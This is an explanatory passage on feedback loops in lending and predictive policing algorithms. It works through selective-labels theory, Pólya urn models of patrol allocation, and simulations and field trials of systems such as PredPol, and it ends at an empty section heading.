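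Kilbertus and colleagues also argue that no starting threshold is low enough, because any hard cut-off rejects some people whose repayment the bank never observes. This seems too strong for their own example. A bank that starts out too lenient rejects nobody worth lending to, and its mistakes show up as defaults, which is why the simulation runs that started out lenient ended well. The argument is stronger when there are many features and nobody knows in advance which kinds of applicant the first rule gets wrong.

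Their solution is an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. A lottery would do this, and so would accepting every n-th applicant regardless of score. An inspectorate could do the equivalent by visiting some premises chosen at random.

### The two-point example

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far a single retraining can go wrong, using an example with only two kinds of applicant. A lender sees one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. Every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. An applicant's score is θx, and the predicted chance of repaying is 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.

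Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the lender had everyone's label, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this expression is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.1, which is at least 0.4 for every permitted θ. The loss therefore rises with θ, so the best model has θ = 0. It predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone and accepts everyone.

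Now let the lender start from θ = 0.01. Applicants with x = −1 score −0.01, so the lender rejects them. The applicants it accepts all have x = 1, and they all repay. On their data the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so retraining moves θ to B. The next round of accepted applicants looks the same, so θ stays there. The model is now as far from the right one as the permitted range allows, even though the population has not changed or reacted to anything.

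With B = 5, the retrained model gives the 90% of applicants who were rejected a 0.7% chance of repaying, though all of them would repay. Its average loss over all applicants is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for the best model. On the lender's own data the loss is below 0.01, so the model looks almost perfect.

The example is contrived. The model has no constant term, so it can't represent "everyone repays", and even the best permitted θ describes these applicants poorly. But the example does show that there is no general guarantee that retraining on accepted cases will end up near the right model.

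### Planning for the worst case

The method that Valdrighi and colleagues propose uses something the lender does have, which is the features of the people it rejected. For a rejected applicant, let α be the unknown chance of repaying. Let L1 be the loss if the applicant would have repaid and L0 the loss if not. The expected loss is

L0 + α(L1 − L0),

which is a straight line in α. If the lender knows that α lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the expected loss is highest at one of those two ends. Training then uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and a worst-case loss for rejected ones. (The actual formula is a smooth curve somewhat above the higher end, because a sharp corner would spoil the mathematics.)

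If the model gives a rejected applicant a 20% chance of repaying, L1 is 1.61 and L0 is 0.22. With limits of 0.1 and 0.4, the highest expected loss is 0.78. With limits of 0 and 1, which always hold but give no information, the highest expected loss is 1.61, and a prediction of 50% minimizes it. So the method discourages confident predictions about people whose outcomes nobody has seen.

In the two-point example, even the empty limits 0 and 1 bring the retrained θ down from B to log(10/9) (about 0.105). The predicted chance for applicants with x = −1 rises from nearly zero to 47%. Although the predictions are much better, these applicants still have a negative score, so the lender still rejects all of them and its decisions are as bad as before.

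Valdrighi and colleagues prove a limit on how far one round of worst-case training can land from where full labels would have led. For logistic regression the distance is at most

(R / γ) × the average of (1 − O)(u − l),

where R is the largest possible size of an applicant's feature vector, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. If the lender rejects 60% of applicants and its limits are 0.1 apart, the average is 0.06. With the empty limits it is 0.6, so the bound is ten times looser.

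Applicants may also react to the model over many rounds. The natural target is then the performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. If the largest one-round gap is κ, the model eventually stays within κ / (1 − η) of that target. The factor η measures how strongly a change in one model affects the next through applicants' reactions, and it must be below 1. At η = 0.5, the bound is twice the one-round gap. The theorem doesn't show that the model converges.

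A lender can get useful limits on a rejected applicant's chance of repaying by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances. Suppose the chance can differ by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted applicants one unit away repay 60% of the time, the rejected applicant's chance is between 45% and 75%.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated lending based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and a penalty for unequal treatment of Black and white applicants. Each decision also slightly raised or lowered credit scores. The worst-case method's loss was close to that of a lender with labels for every applicant, and its final model was closer to the stable model than any rival's. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, and pooling accepted applicants from the last three rounds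 hardly helped, since all three rounds left out much the same people. A doubly robust estimator diverged; this standard correction requires every case to have some chance of being labeled.

The distance to the stable model may not matter much in practice. An older method for selective labels ended farther from it but still matched the fully informed lender's loss in simulations where applicants' credit scores reacted more strongly. The worst-case method's loss was 0.336 even when the assumed rate of change was 50% too high or too low. Setting the rate too low brought the model closer to the stable model, but the limits could then be false and the guarantee would no longer apply.

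A real lender would not know the 0.15 and couldn't learn it from the people it accepts, because two repayment curves can match above the cut-off and differ below it. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore also estimated the rate from simulated applicants accepted at random, using a method designed to err on the high side. The estimate was 0.46 with 200 applicants and 0.29 with 2,000. Using the second figure raised the loss by only 0.001, but the lender had to give 2,000 people loans regardless of their scores.

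## Why patrol allocation can concentrate out of proportion to crime

Accepting some applicants by lottery lets a lender keep learning about people it would otherwise reject, but a lottery does not prevent every kind of feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a police officer who draws lots each day to decide where to patrol, with odds that depend on how many crimes the police have recorded in each place. The paper proves that her patrols can still end up concentrated in one district. Predictive policing software also uses past records to suggest where officers should go.

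### One officer, two districts and an urn

The officer has an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in district A, and each black ball for one recorded in district B. Every morning she draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district where that crime was recorded. If she records a crime there, she adds one ball of the same colour. With 30 red and 20 black balls, she has a 60% chance of going to A.

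Let λA be the chance that a day's patrol in A records a crime, and λB the same for B. In the model, these chances match the true crime rates and never change. In the basic version, residents don't report crimes, so a district adds no records on a day without a patrol. *Predictive Policing*, a survey for mathematicians by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, lists the same assumptions and adds that the model keeps only a count of past crimes.

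Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, so A should get λA / (λA + λB) of the patrols. If the rates are 11% in A and 10% in B, A's share is 11/21, or 52.4%.

The problem here comes from using the number of recorded crimes without accounting for how many patrols it took to find them. Selective labels alone should do no harm, because the usual conditions are met. The officer chooses using only recorded information, and both districts always have some chance of a patrol.

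### Equal crime rates

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate. Days without a recorded crime leave the urn unchanged, so we can ignore them. On the other days, the chance that the new ball is red equals the share of red balls already in the urn. This process is called Pólya's urn and dates from 1923.

Start with one ball of each colour. The chance that the first three recorded crimes occur in A, A and B, in that order, is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For the order A, B, A it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order makes no difference, because the same numerators appear in a different sequence over the same denominators. In general, any particular order of n records with k in A has probability

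k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1 / (n + 1), whatever k is. After 99 records, then, every split from 0–99 to 99–0 has a 1% chance.

As records accumulate, A's share of patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the officer never discovers that the districts are identical.

If the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, the final share of red balls follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1). *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the proof and notes that economists call this behaviour "lock-in". The mean of the distribution is a / (a + b), which is the starting share. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 600 and 400,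 the standard deviation is about 1.5 points. If the police recorded more crimes in A only because they used to patrol it more, the urn will preserve the old imbalance almost exactly.

This is not yet a runaway feedback loop, since neither district ends up with everything and the imbalance does not grow on average.

### Ten per cent against eleven

Now let the rates differ. Let s be the share of red balls and T the total number of balls. With probability s × λA the officer records a crime in A, and the red share rises by (1 − s) / (T + 1). With probability (1 − s) × λB she records one in B, and the red share falls by s / (T + 1). The expected change is therefore

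s (1 − s) (λA − λB) / (T + 1).

If λA is larger, this is positive for every s between 0 and 1, so the share is pulled upward even at 52.4%, where it ought to stay. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, proves that the share in an urn of this type converges to a point where the pull is zero and small disturbances are corrected. Here, that point is s = 1. The pull is also zero at s = 0, but a single red ball starts moving the share away from it. So in the long run all patrols end up in A, whatever the starting counts, as long as there is at least one ball of each colour.

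A small difference in crime rates eventually sends all patrols to one area because it affects the records twice, once through the crime rate and again through the number of patrols. Suppose the officer patrols in proportion to the crime rates, with 1,100 days in A and 1,000 in B. She can expect to record 121 crimes in A and 100 in B. The ratio of crime rates is 110 to 100, but the ratio of new records is 121 to 100. Allocating patrols by these records sends still more of them to A, which widens the gap in the next records. A's share keeps growing because a patrol day there produces more records on average than a day in B.

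If a police force keeps all its records, the takeover is so slow that the force will never come near the theorem's limit. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, show that after n patrols the losing district's share shrinks in proportion to n^(λB/λA − 1). With rates of 11% and 10% this is n^(−1/11), so halving B's share takes 2,048 times as many patrols. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and every day adds exactly the expected number, A's share reaches 61% after about 21,000 daily patrols, or 58 years, and 90% after about three trillion patrols.

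Patrols concentrate much faster when a force ignores old records. If it makes many patrols a year and sets each year's shares using only the previous year's records, the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by 10% a year. Starting from equal shares, A has 72% of patrols after ten years and more than 90% after 24.

Giving old records less weight can lead to one district getting every patrol, even when the districts have equal crime rates. Pemantle covers urns in which the number of balls added changes over time. Each new batch makes up some fraction of the urn, and one colour takes over completely if the squares of these fractions have an infinite sum. If every patrol records a crime and the force reduces the weight of all old records by 1% a day, each new record will always make up about 1% of the total. The sum of the squares is then infinite, so one of two identical districts, chosen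 by chance, eventually gets every patrol. If the force keeps all records at full weight, each new record makes up a smaller share of the total and the sum is finite, so the condition for a takeover isn't met.

Keeping the records also lets an analyst recover the true crime rates, even while the allocation goes wrong. May and Flournoy prove that even the losing district keeps getting patrols indefinitely, so the number of recorded crimes per patrol converges to the true rate in both districts. An analyst who divided each district's recorded crimes by its patrols would eventually find 11% and 10%.

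### The Oakland calculation

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model for Oakland, California, using data from Lum and Isaac's 2016 simulation of drug policing. They compared the district that had the most recorded drug crimes to two others.

| District | Starting count | Estimated crimes per day | Correct share for the top district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 609 | 3.69 | |
| Second | 379 | 2.82 | 56.7% |
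| Third | 7 | 2.36 | 61.0% |

The police records contain 87 times as many crimes for the top district as for the third, though the top district's estimated crime rate is only about 1.6 times as high.

Ensign and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each pairing. Each simulation covered 1,000 days and used a decay of 0.01 to make older records count for less. Without a correction, patrols did not settle at the correct shares. By a rough calculation, if every patrol adds its district's average daily number of crimes to that district's count and all counts shrink by 1% a day, the top district in the first pairing goes from 62% of patrols at the start to about 94% by day 1,000. Without the decay, it would reach about 70%.

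In the second pairing, the top district already has 98.9% of patrols on the first day. The third district is expected to get only three or four patrols in the 1,000 days, although its estimated crime rate would justify 390. Most of that error was there at the start, and the feedback mainly prevents the officer from correcting it.

### Keeping fewer records from the district with more patrols

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw some records away. When the officer records a crime in A, she adds the ball with probability 1 − s, which is B's current share. When she records one in B, she adds the ball with probability s. The expected number of balls added in a day is then

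- for A: s × λA × (1 − s)
- for B: (1 − s) × λB × s.

Both lines contain s (1 − s), so the patrol shares cancel and the ratio of expected additions is λA to λB. If A has 90% of the patrols and the rates are 11% in A and 10% in B, the expected additions are 0.0099 and 0.0090 balls a day, a ratio of 110 to 100. Each added ball is red with probability λA / (λA + λB), regardless of what is already in the urn, so the share of red balls approaches the correct 52.4% over time.

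This filtering is a form of inverse probability weighting. A district's labelling probability is its share of patrols, so the usual weights would be 1/s for a crime in A and 1/(1 − s) for one in B. Multiplying both by s(1 − s) gives 1 − s and s, the probabilities of keeping a record. Ensign and colleagues link this to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians use to correct for unequal chances of selection. Filtering discards data that weighting would use, but a police force can do it without access to the software's internals, by changing only the records it feeds in.

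The correction discards the largest share of records when patrol shares are very unequal, which is when it is most needed. With equal patrol shares, the officer discards half her records. In the second Oakland pairing, she would at first keep an average of about one record every two weeks, out of more than 50. A district whose share has fallen to exactly zero can't recover, because she never goes there to find anything.

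The correction also depends on knowing the real patrol probabilities. Suppose the urn gives A a 60% chance, but the officer prefers A and goes there on 80% of days. If she filters by the urn's shares, the kept records from A and B will be in the ratio 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.6, or nearly 3 to 1.

### Crimes that residents report

Police forces also hear about crimes from victims and witnesses, and these reports can arrive from a district with no patrol. Ensign and colleagues added them to the model. Let w be the weight on reported crimes and 1 − w the weight on crimes that officers discover. The expected additions become

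- for A: λA × (w + (1 − w) s)
- for B: λB × (w + (1 − w)(1 − s)).

The long-run share is the value of s at which the additions are in the same ratio as s to 1 − s. Solving for it gives these shares for the district with more crime:

| Weight on reports | Rates 11% and 10% | Oakland, top and second | Oakland, top and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
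| 10% | 62.4% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 100% | 52.4% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

The bottom row gives the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can "attenuate" the runaway effect but "cannot entirely remove it". The table supports this, although at equal weights the remaining error is at most five percentage points. The starting counts also stop mattering in the long run, because both districts produce some new evidence every day.

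The exception is when the two districts have equal crime rates. Any weight on reports above zero then eventually brings the patrols to an even split. Pemantle says many people find this counterintuitive, because it holds even if each draw from the urn adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. But the approach to an even split can be very slow. With a 10% weight on reports, the total number of patrols has to grow about 45-fold to halve an existing imbalance.

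All of this assumes that residents of both districts report the same fraction of crimes. If people in B report half as often, even a model trained only on reports will send too few patrols there.

Reports don't depend on where the officer went, so filtering them would overcorrect. If all the data in the second Oakland pairing were reports and the force filtered them by patrol share, the top district would end up with 55.6% of patrols instead of 61.0%. A force therefore has to know how each record arose before applying the correction.

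Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* that the correction is designed for models trained on arrests, and that it is unclear whether it applies to newer systems that also use the weather, the time of day or the locations of liquor shops. Two of the five authors work for SoundThinking, which sells such a system. Its product relies mostly on crimes that victims and other citizens report. Unlike the urn model, it also blocks an area for a while after a visit, so officers have to patrol elsewhere before returning.

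### If patrols deter crime

In the urn model, patrols do not change a district's crime rate. However, a 2018 National Academies review cited by Einarsson and colleagues found strong evidence that patrolling hot spots reduces crime in the short term without simply moving it to the surrounding streets.

Deterrence can keep one district from taking all the patrols. Suppose daily patrols would cut A's crime rate by some percentage, and less frequent patrols would cut it proportionally less. At rates of 11% and 10%, A can keep all the patrols only if the cut is no more than about 9%, since a larger one would leave A with less crime than B. If the cut is 30% and B responds in the same way, A settles at about 63% of patrols, which is still more than 52.4%. The Oakland districts differ more, so keeping one district from taking all the patrols there would require a cut of more than 24% in the first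 pairing or 36% in the second.

Heavier patrolling may also raise the detection rate, which pushes the other way.

Because the urn model chooses districts by lottery, it also concentrates patrols less than some real allocation rules do. If the officer always went to the district with more records, she would go to the same place every day, and each crime she found would extend its lead. Even the district with less crime could keep all the patrols if it started one record ahead.

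### Whether patrols should be proportional to crime

May and Flournoy studied the same kind of urn as a way to run clinical trials. The colours are two treatments, and each success adds a ball of that treatment's colour. They call this design "optimal" and ethically desirable because the share of patients on the worse treatment falls to zero. The same mathematics applies to patrols, so sending every patrol to one district is a failure only if the police want something other than the most recorded crimes per patrol.

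Catching as many crimes as possible does not necessarily require sending every officer to the same district. *Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) replaces the goal of proportional patrols with that of leaving as few crimes uncaught as possible, assuming each officer can catch one crime a day. For example, if three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes and four officers are split 1, 3 and 0, the officers catch two crimes and miss five, while two of the officers in the second district have nothing to do.

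The police can't observe the five missed crimes, but they can count the two idle officers. The difference between these numbers is always three, however the force splits its four officers, because each crime an officer catches lowers both numbers by one. So the deployment that misses the fewest crimes is also the one with the fewest idle officers. The paper uses this to give a learning method whose average daily loss in excess of the best fixed deployment's shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days.

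Proportional patrols make sense as a fairness goal under some assumptions. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) defines an allocation as fair if an offender has the same chance of being caught in every group. If officers can pick out offenders precisely, that chance is the number of officers assigned to the group divided by its number of offenders, so patrols should be proportional to crime. If officers stop people at random, the chance is the number of officers divided by the group's whole population, so fairness requires equal patrols per resident, even if one district has twice as much crime. For the first case, the paper describes a method that estimates how many offenders each group has, allowing for those whom officers had no capacity to find. The method converges to the best fair allocation even though, as in the urn model, it learns only from places where it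 sends officers.

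## What simulations and field studies of predictive policing found

Ensign and colleagues proved that patrols can end up concentrated in one district if the assumptions of their urn model hold. For a real police force to get into such a runaway feedback loop, four things have to be true:

1. The model learns from recorded crime.
2. Officers record more crime in the places they patrol more.
3. Officers patrol where the model predicts crime.
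4. Nobody discounts the extra records before the model learns from them.

A feedback loop can make biased predictions worse only if officers go where the model directs them and their patrols produce extra records. The predictions may still be biased if either condition fails. Simulations usually assume that both hold, so field studies are needed to test them.

### The crimes PredPol learns from

Most of the research concerns PredPol, a program that professors at UCLA developed from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and estimates a crime rate for each box before every shift:

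λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)).

Here μ is the box's long-run background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, at times t_i. Each new crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades. With θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day (invented values), a burglary today adds 0.02 expected crimes a day at first, half as much a week later, and 0.2 in total.

PredPol learns from recorded crime, using only the type, time and location of past crimes, as Jabri explains in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). But a feedback loop arises only from records that exist because of a patrol, and most crime records would exist without one. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the usual figures, with victims or witnesses making about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. In the urn model with crime rates of 11%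 and 10%, if patrols produced 6% of all records, the district with more crime would end up with 52.5% of the patrols instead of the correct 52.4%.

Much therefore depends on which crimes an agency tells the software to predict. Drug and traffic offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so officers probably produce most of those records themselves. Burglaries are at the other extreme. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, describes Precobs, a program used in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that predicts only burglaries. (The report also notes that the Dutch police were using a system called CAS nationwide.)

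Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that most place-based systems rely on crimes reported by the public, so any feedback loop would direct officers towards places where citizens are asking for help. This is true of many agencies but not all. The Markup, a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions made for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021. The predictions included nearly 9,600 of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, and many of drink-driving and traffic offences.

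### Biased records in Oakland and Bogotá

In the best-known simulation of predictive policing, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's drug-crime records from 2010 and 2011. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, according to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Lum and Isaac also used a public health survey and census data to estimate where Oakland's drug users lived, and found them spread much more widely. When they simulated officers finding additional crime in the targeted places, the algorithm picked those places more and more often.

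Critics objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the Oakland data were also crime reports and included incidents that led to no arrest. It also says that any police data will over-represent places where officers pay more attention or residents report more. Critics also pointed out that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police, and they say their argument applies to any crime. A third objection was that people don't always take drugs where they live. The FAQ replies that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing.

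The reply about crime reports is right that a model can inherit bias from any kind of police data, but the model amplifies that bias only if new patrols add to the imbalance. Patrols very likely do this for drug offences and probably do it much less for burglaries that victims report. Lum and Isaac's choice of drug crime therefore matters more than HRDAG suggests. It gave them an independent yardstick, but drug crime is also the kind of crime for which a feedback loop is most plausible. Their simulation also assumed that officers would find more crime in the targeted places, so it is not evidence that they do.

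Victims' reports can bias a model's predictions even without a feedback loop. Akpinar and co-authors showed this in a simulation of Bogotá, which Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes at each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some according to how often the district's residents report crimes. They trained two models on the remaining crimes, one similar to PredPol and one a simple moving average. Both predicted too few hot spots in districts where people report less, regardless of how much crime there was. The simulation contained no patrols, so a feedback loop cannot explain the result.

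This kind of bias is hard to correct from police records alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual profile does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

### Simulated patrols that record more crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) simulated crimes scattered at random over 1,600 cells. They assumed that the police would record about 30% of crimes regardless of the predictions of PredPol's model, and a larger share in cells with higher predictions. Within ten simulated days, the cells had begun to separate into a group with heavy recording and a group without, although true crime was spread evenly. Chapman and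 colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even without biased data.

Their own results suggest a different conclusion. When they ran the model without any extra police recording, it correctly treated the crimes as random background and no hot spots formed. Semsar and colleagues object that this run changed the data and left the model alone, so it can't show that the model is to blame. I.e. the extra recording was what the loop needed. (They also suggest that hot spots may have formed because police went only to the ten top-ranked areas. That doesn't match the paper's description, in which recording rises gradually with the prediction in each cell.)

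The loop also depended on how many more crimes the police recorded when they patrolled. When they recorded more crimes without a patrol and patrols added fewer, the cells did not separate. The clearest loops appeared at implausibly high crime levels, in one case 16,000 incidents a day, or ten per cell. With crime levels based on British police data, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive.

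FRA's simulations also assumed a strong patrol effect, with a police visit making officers five times as likely to detect a crime. The simplest simulation had two districts with equal crime and no reports from victims, with patrols initially split 20/80 between them. When FRA allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80. When it used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, one district had every patrol after about 40 weeks.

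FRA then started the classifier from an even split and ran the simulation ten times. Each district ended up with all the patrols in five of the runs. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. FRA attributes this concentration of patrols to machine-learning models overreacting to small chance differences in the data. Any rule that gives the leading district a larger share of patrols than its share of records would have the same effect. If a district with 55% of the records gets 60% of the patrols, its share of the next batch of records will be higher than 55%.

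Reports from victims helped when residents of both districts reported crime equally often. But if reporting rates differed by more than a factor of two and the districts had nearly equal amounts of actual crime, most patrols went to the district with less crime. The same could happen without any reports if crimes in one district were easier for officers to see.

FRA's larger simulation had 25 districts, an earthquake model like PredPol's, and a rule that sent most patrols to a fixed number of top-ranked districts. True crime was equal everywhere, but five districts started with historical records about 50% higher than the rest. After a simulated year, the estimates for those five had risen and the estimates for the others had fallen, and this lasted through the second year. In another run, the model came to overestimate crime in the top districts even though the historical records were accurate.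 The patrol rule must be partly responsible, because it concentrates patrols in a fixed number of districts even when all 25 have the same amount of crime.

FRA's simulations are fully automated, but its report notes that real officers would question predictions and consider other information. The simulations therefore show how a loop could form if officers obeyed the model and a visit multiplied detection by five, and both assumptions need to be checked in the field.

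### What happened to crime records in one US city

Jabri examined how patrols affected records in an unnamed US city of more than a million people. Each day, PredPol gave officers the 24 highest-risk boxes in every district. On 20 November 2019, the city added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used for the predictions, which changed the list. The software kept calculating the old list, but officers no longer saw it.

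Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the old list while officers were receiving it with boxes on the old list after they stopped receiving it. The same formula rated both sets high-risk, but only the first set had been on the officers' maps because of that rating. Jabri also adjusted for each box's usual crime level, its recent crimes, changes over time in each district, and whether the box was on the new list. The data cover 8,224 boxes from May 2019 to March 2020.

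The table gives the results per 1,000 boxes per day shift. The 95% intervals follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Recorded incidents | Average in listed boxes | Effect of sending officers the list | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.35 | −2.91 | −5.81 to −0.01 |
| Shots-fired calls | 0.49 | +0.58 | 0.07 to 1.09 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.68 | +0.78 | −0.06 to 1.62 |

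Recorded serious crime fell by about 31% of its average. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes, since the total for each box and its eight neighbours fell by 4.84 incidents, or 19%. Shots-fired calls rose, perhaps because officers heard the shots themselves or because residents are more willing to call when police are nearby. Traffic incidents may also have risen, as expected for offences that officers discover themselves.

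The direction of the feedback depended on the type of crime. The city did not use traffic incidents for its predictions, but it did use shots-fired calls and most of the serious crimes. Adding the two effects gives a fall of about 2.3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. If that is roughly right for the crimes the software counted, patrols made the listed boxes look safer in the next round, which would push later patrols away from them. Jabri stresses that the results are evidence of feedback, which could amplify existing inequities, but for most of these crimes the measured effect works against a runaway loop.

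These estimates are uncertain, and the interval for serious crime almost reaches zero. Officers received the old list from May to November but not during the winter, so a seasonal change that affected only the riskiest boxes could distort the comparison. A second analysis compared boxes just above and just below PredPol's cut-off and found a larger fall in serious crime, of 4.95 per 1,000. But Jabri had to reconstruct the risk scores with a neural network. The method requires the network to predict perfectly which boxes made the list, but it was right only about 92% of the time. The March 2023 draft dropped the misclassified boxes, and its standard errors did not include the uncertainty from reconstructing the scores.

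Jabri also found that being on the list widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime in a box and its surroundings, the disparity grew mainly because arrests of white people fell by 0.64 per 1,000 from an expected 0.94. Arrests of Black people showed no clear change, with an estimated rise of 0.47 from an expected 1.95. The two proportional changes differed significantly (p = 0.019). For arrests in traffic incidents, the disparity seems to have grown because officers arrested more Black people (p = 0.047). Arrests for serious property crime showed no significant difference.

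Inside the boxes, the estimates imply fewer than one arrest of a white person for serious violence per 10,000 boxes per shift, so a few arrests more or less could affect the results. The disparities could also arise without a feedback loop, because arrests were not an input to the predictions and officers could treat people unequally in a listed box on the first day the software was in use.

### Predictive policing against hot spots policing

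Police forces that don't buy predictive software often use hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recent crime. This method also relies on police records, so it could create the same kind of feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues compared hot spots policing with predictive policing in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, which started in January 2019 and used the city's real crime records.

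One simulation study compared a version of PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, one using a month of records and the other a year or more. Its eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the share of crimes residents reported (40% or none). Each officer in a neighbourhood had a separate 50% chance of detecting each crime there.

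On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap in police relative to crime between Black and White neighbourhoods in six settings. But it got worse faster on most measures. Inequality in patrols between neighbourhoods grew during the simulation in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month version of hot spots policing, and in three with the version that had a longer memory. On the last day, the longer-memory version was the most accurate in six settings.

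That version also changed more slowly than the others by most measures, which fits the urn result that keeping old records slows a loop. But the simulated year began with complete historical records, so a method that kept old records also had good data to use. Semsar and colleagues expect that a longer run could change the ranking.

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults only, nearly all the neighbourhoods that most often got more than their share of police were Black. With all crimes, PredPol's patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed included Canton and Mount Vernon, which are mostly White. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance the records and the patrol rule produce, whichever racial group it affects.

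This doesn't mean that predictive policing would treat Black residents of Baltimore fairly. The simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, so it can't detect any bias that was already in them. It also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and its patrols never deter anyone, whereas Jabri found that patrols did deter serious crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

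Los Angeles tested predictive policing in the field in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. To predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars, an algorithm and a crime analyst each picked 20 boxes on a map of a division every day. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random each day, and did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it.

Brantingham and colleagues used the trial to look for racial bias in arrests. The total number of arrests was not significantly different on algorithm days and analyst days in any division. Nor was the racial mix of people arrested (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, though, officers made far more arrests on algorithm days:

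| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per recorded crime, analysts | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The paper attributes the extra arrests to extra crime, since the boxes the algorithm picked had two to three times as many recorded crimes, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. This is reasonable if the public reported those crimes. But if officers discovered some of them on patrol, each discovery would raise both the number of arrests and the number of recorded crimes. Dividing one by the other would then hide the effect of patrols on the data, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

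Inside the boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182 across the three divisions, arrests of Latinos from 67 to 112, and arrests of white people from 20 to 32. The change in the racial mix was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests of white people, the test could easily have missed a moderate change. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, and they say the results may not hold if a force uses data on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

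Even with perfect data, this trial could not have detected a feedback loop, because a loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. The analysts could use all the technology and intelligence their division had, presumably including records of past crimes, so their choices may also have been part of a loop. The two methods also alternated in the same streets, so anything officers recorded on an algorithm day was available to both the analyst and the algorithm the next morning. To test for a loop, a city would have to assign the two methods to separate areas, let each learn only from its own area's records, and track where the patrols went over many months.

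The trial produced some evidence on whether patrols deter crime. When officers spent an average amount of time in the boxes, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically significant, and the difference between the two falls was not. If patrols reduce burglaries and car thefts, they also reduce the number of reports from victims.

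### Whether officers go where the software sends them

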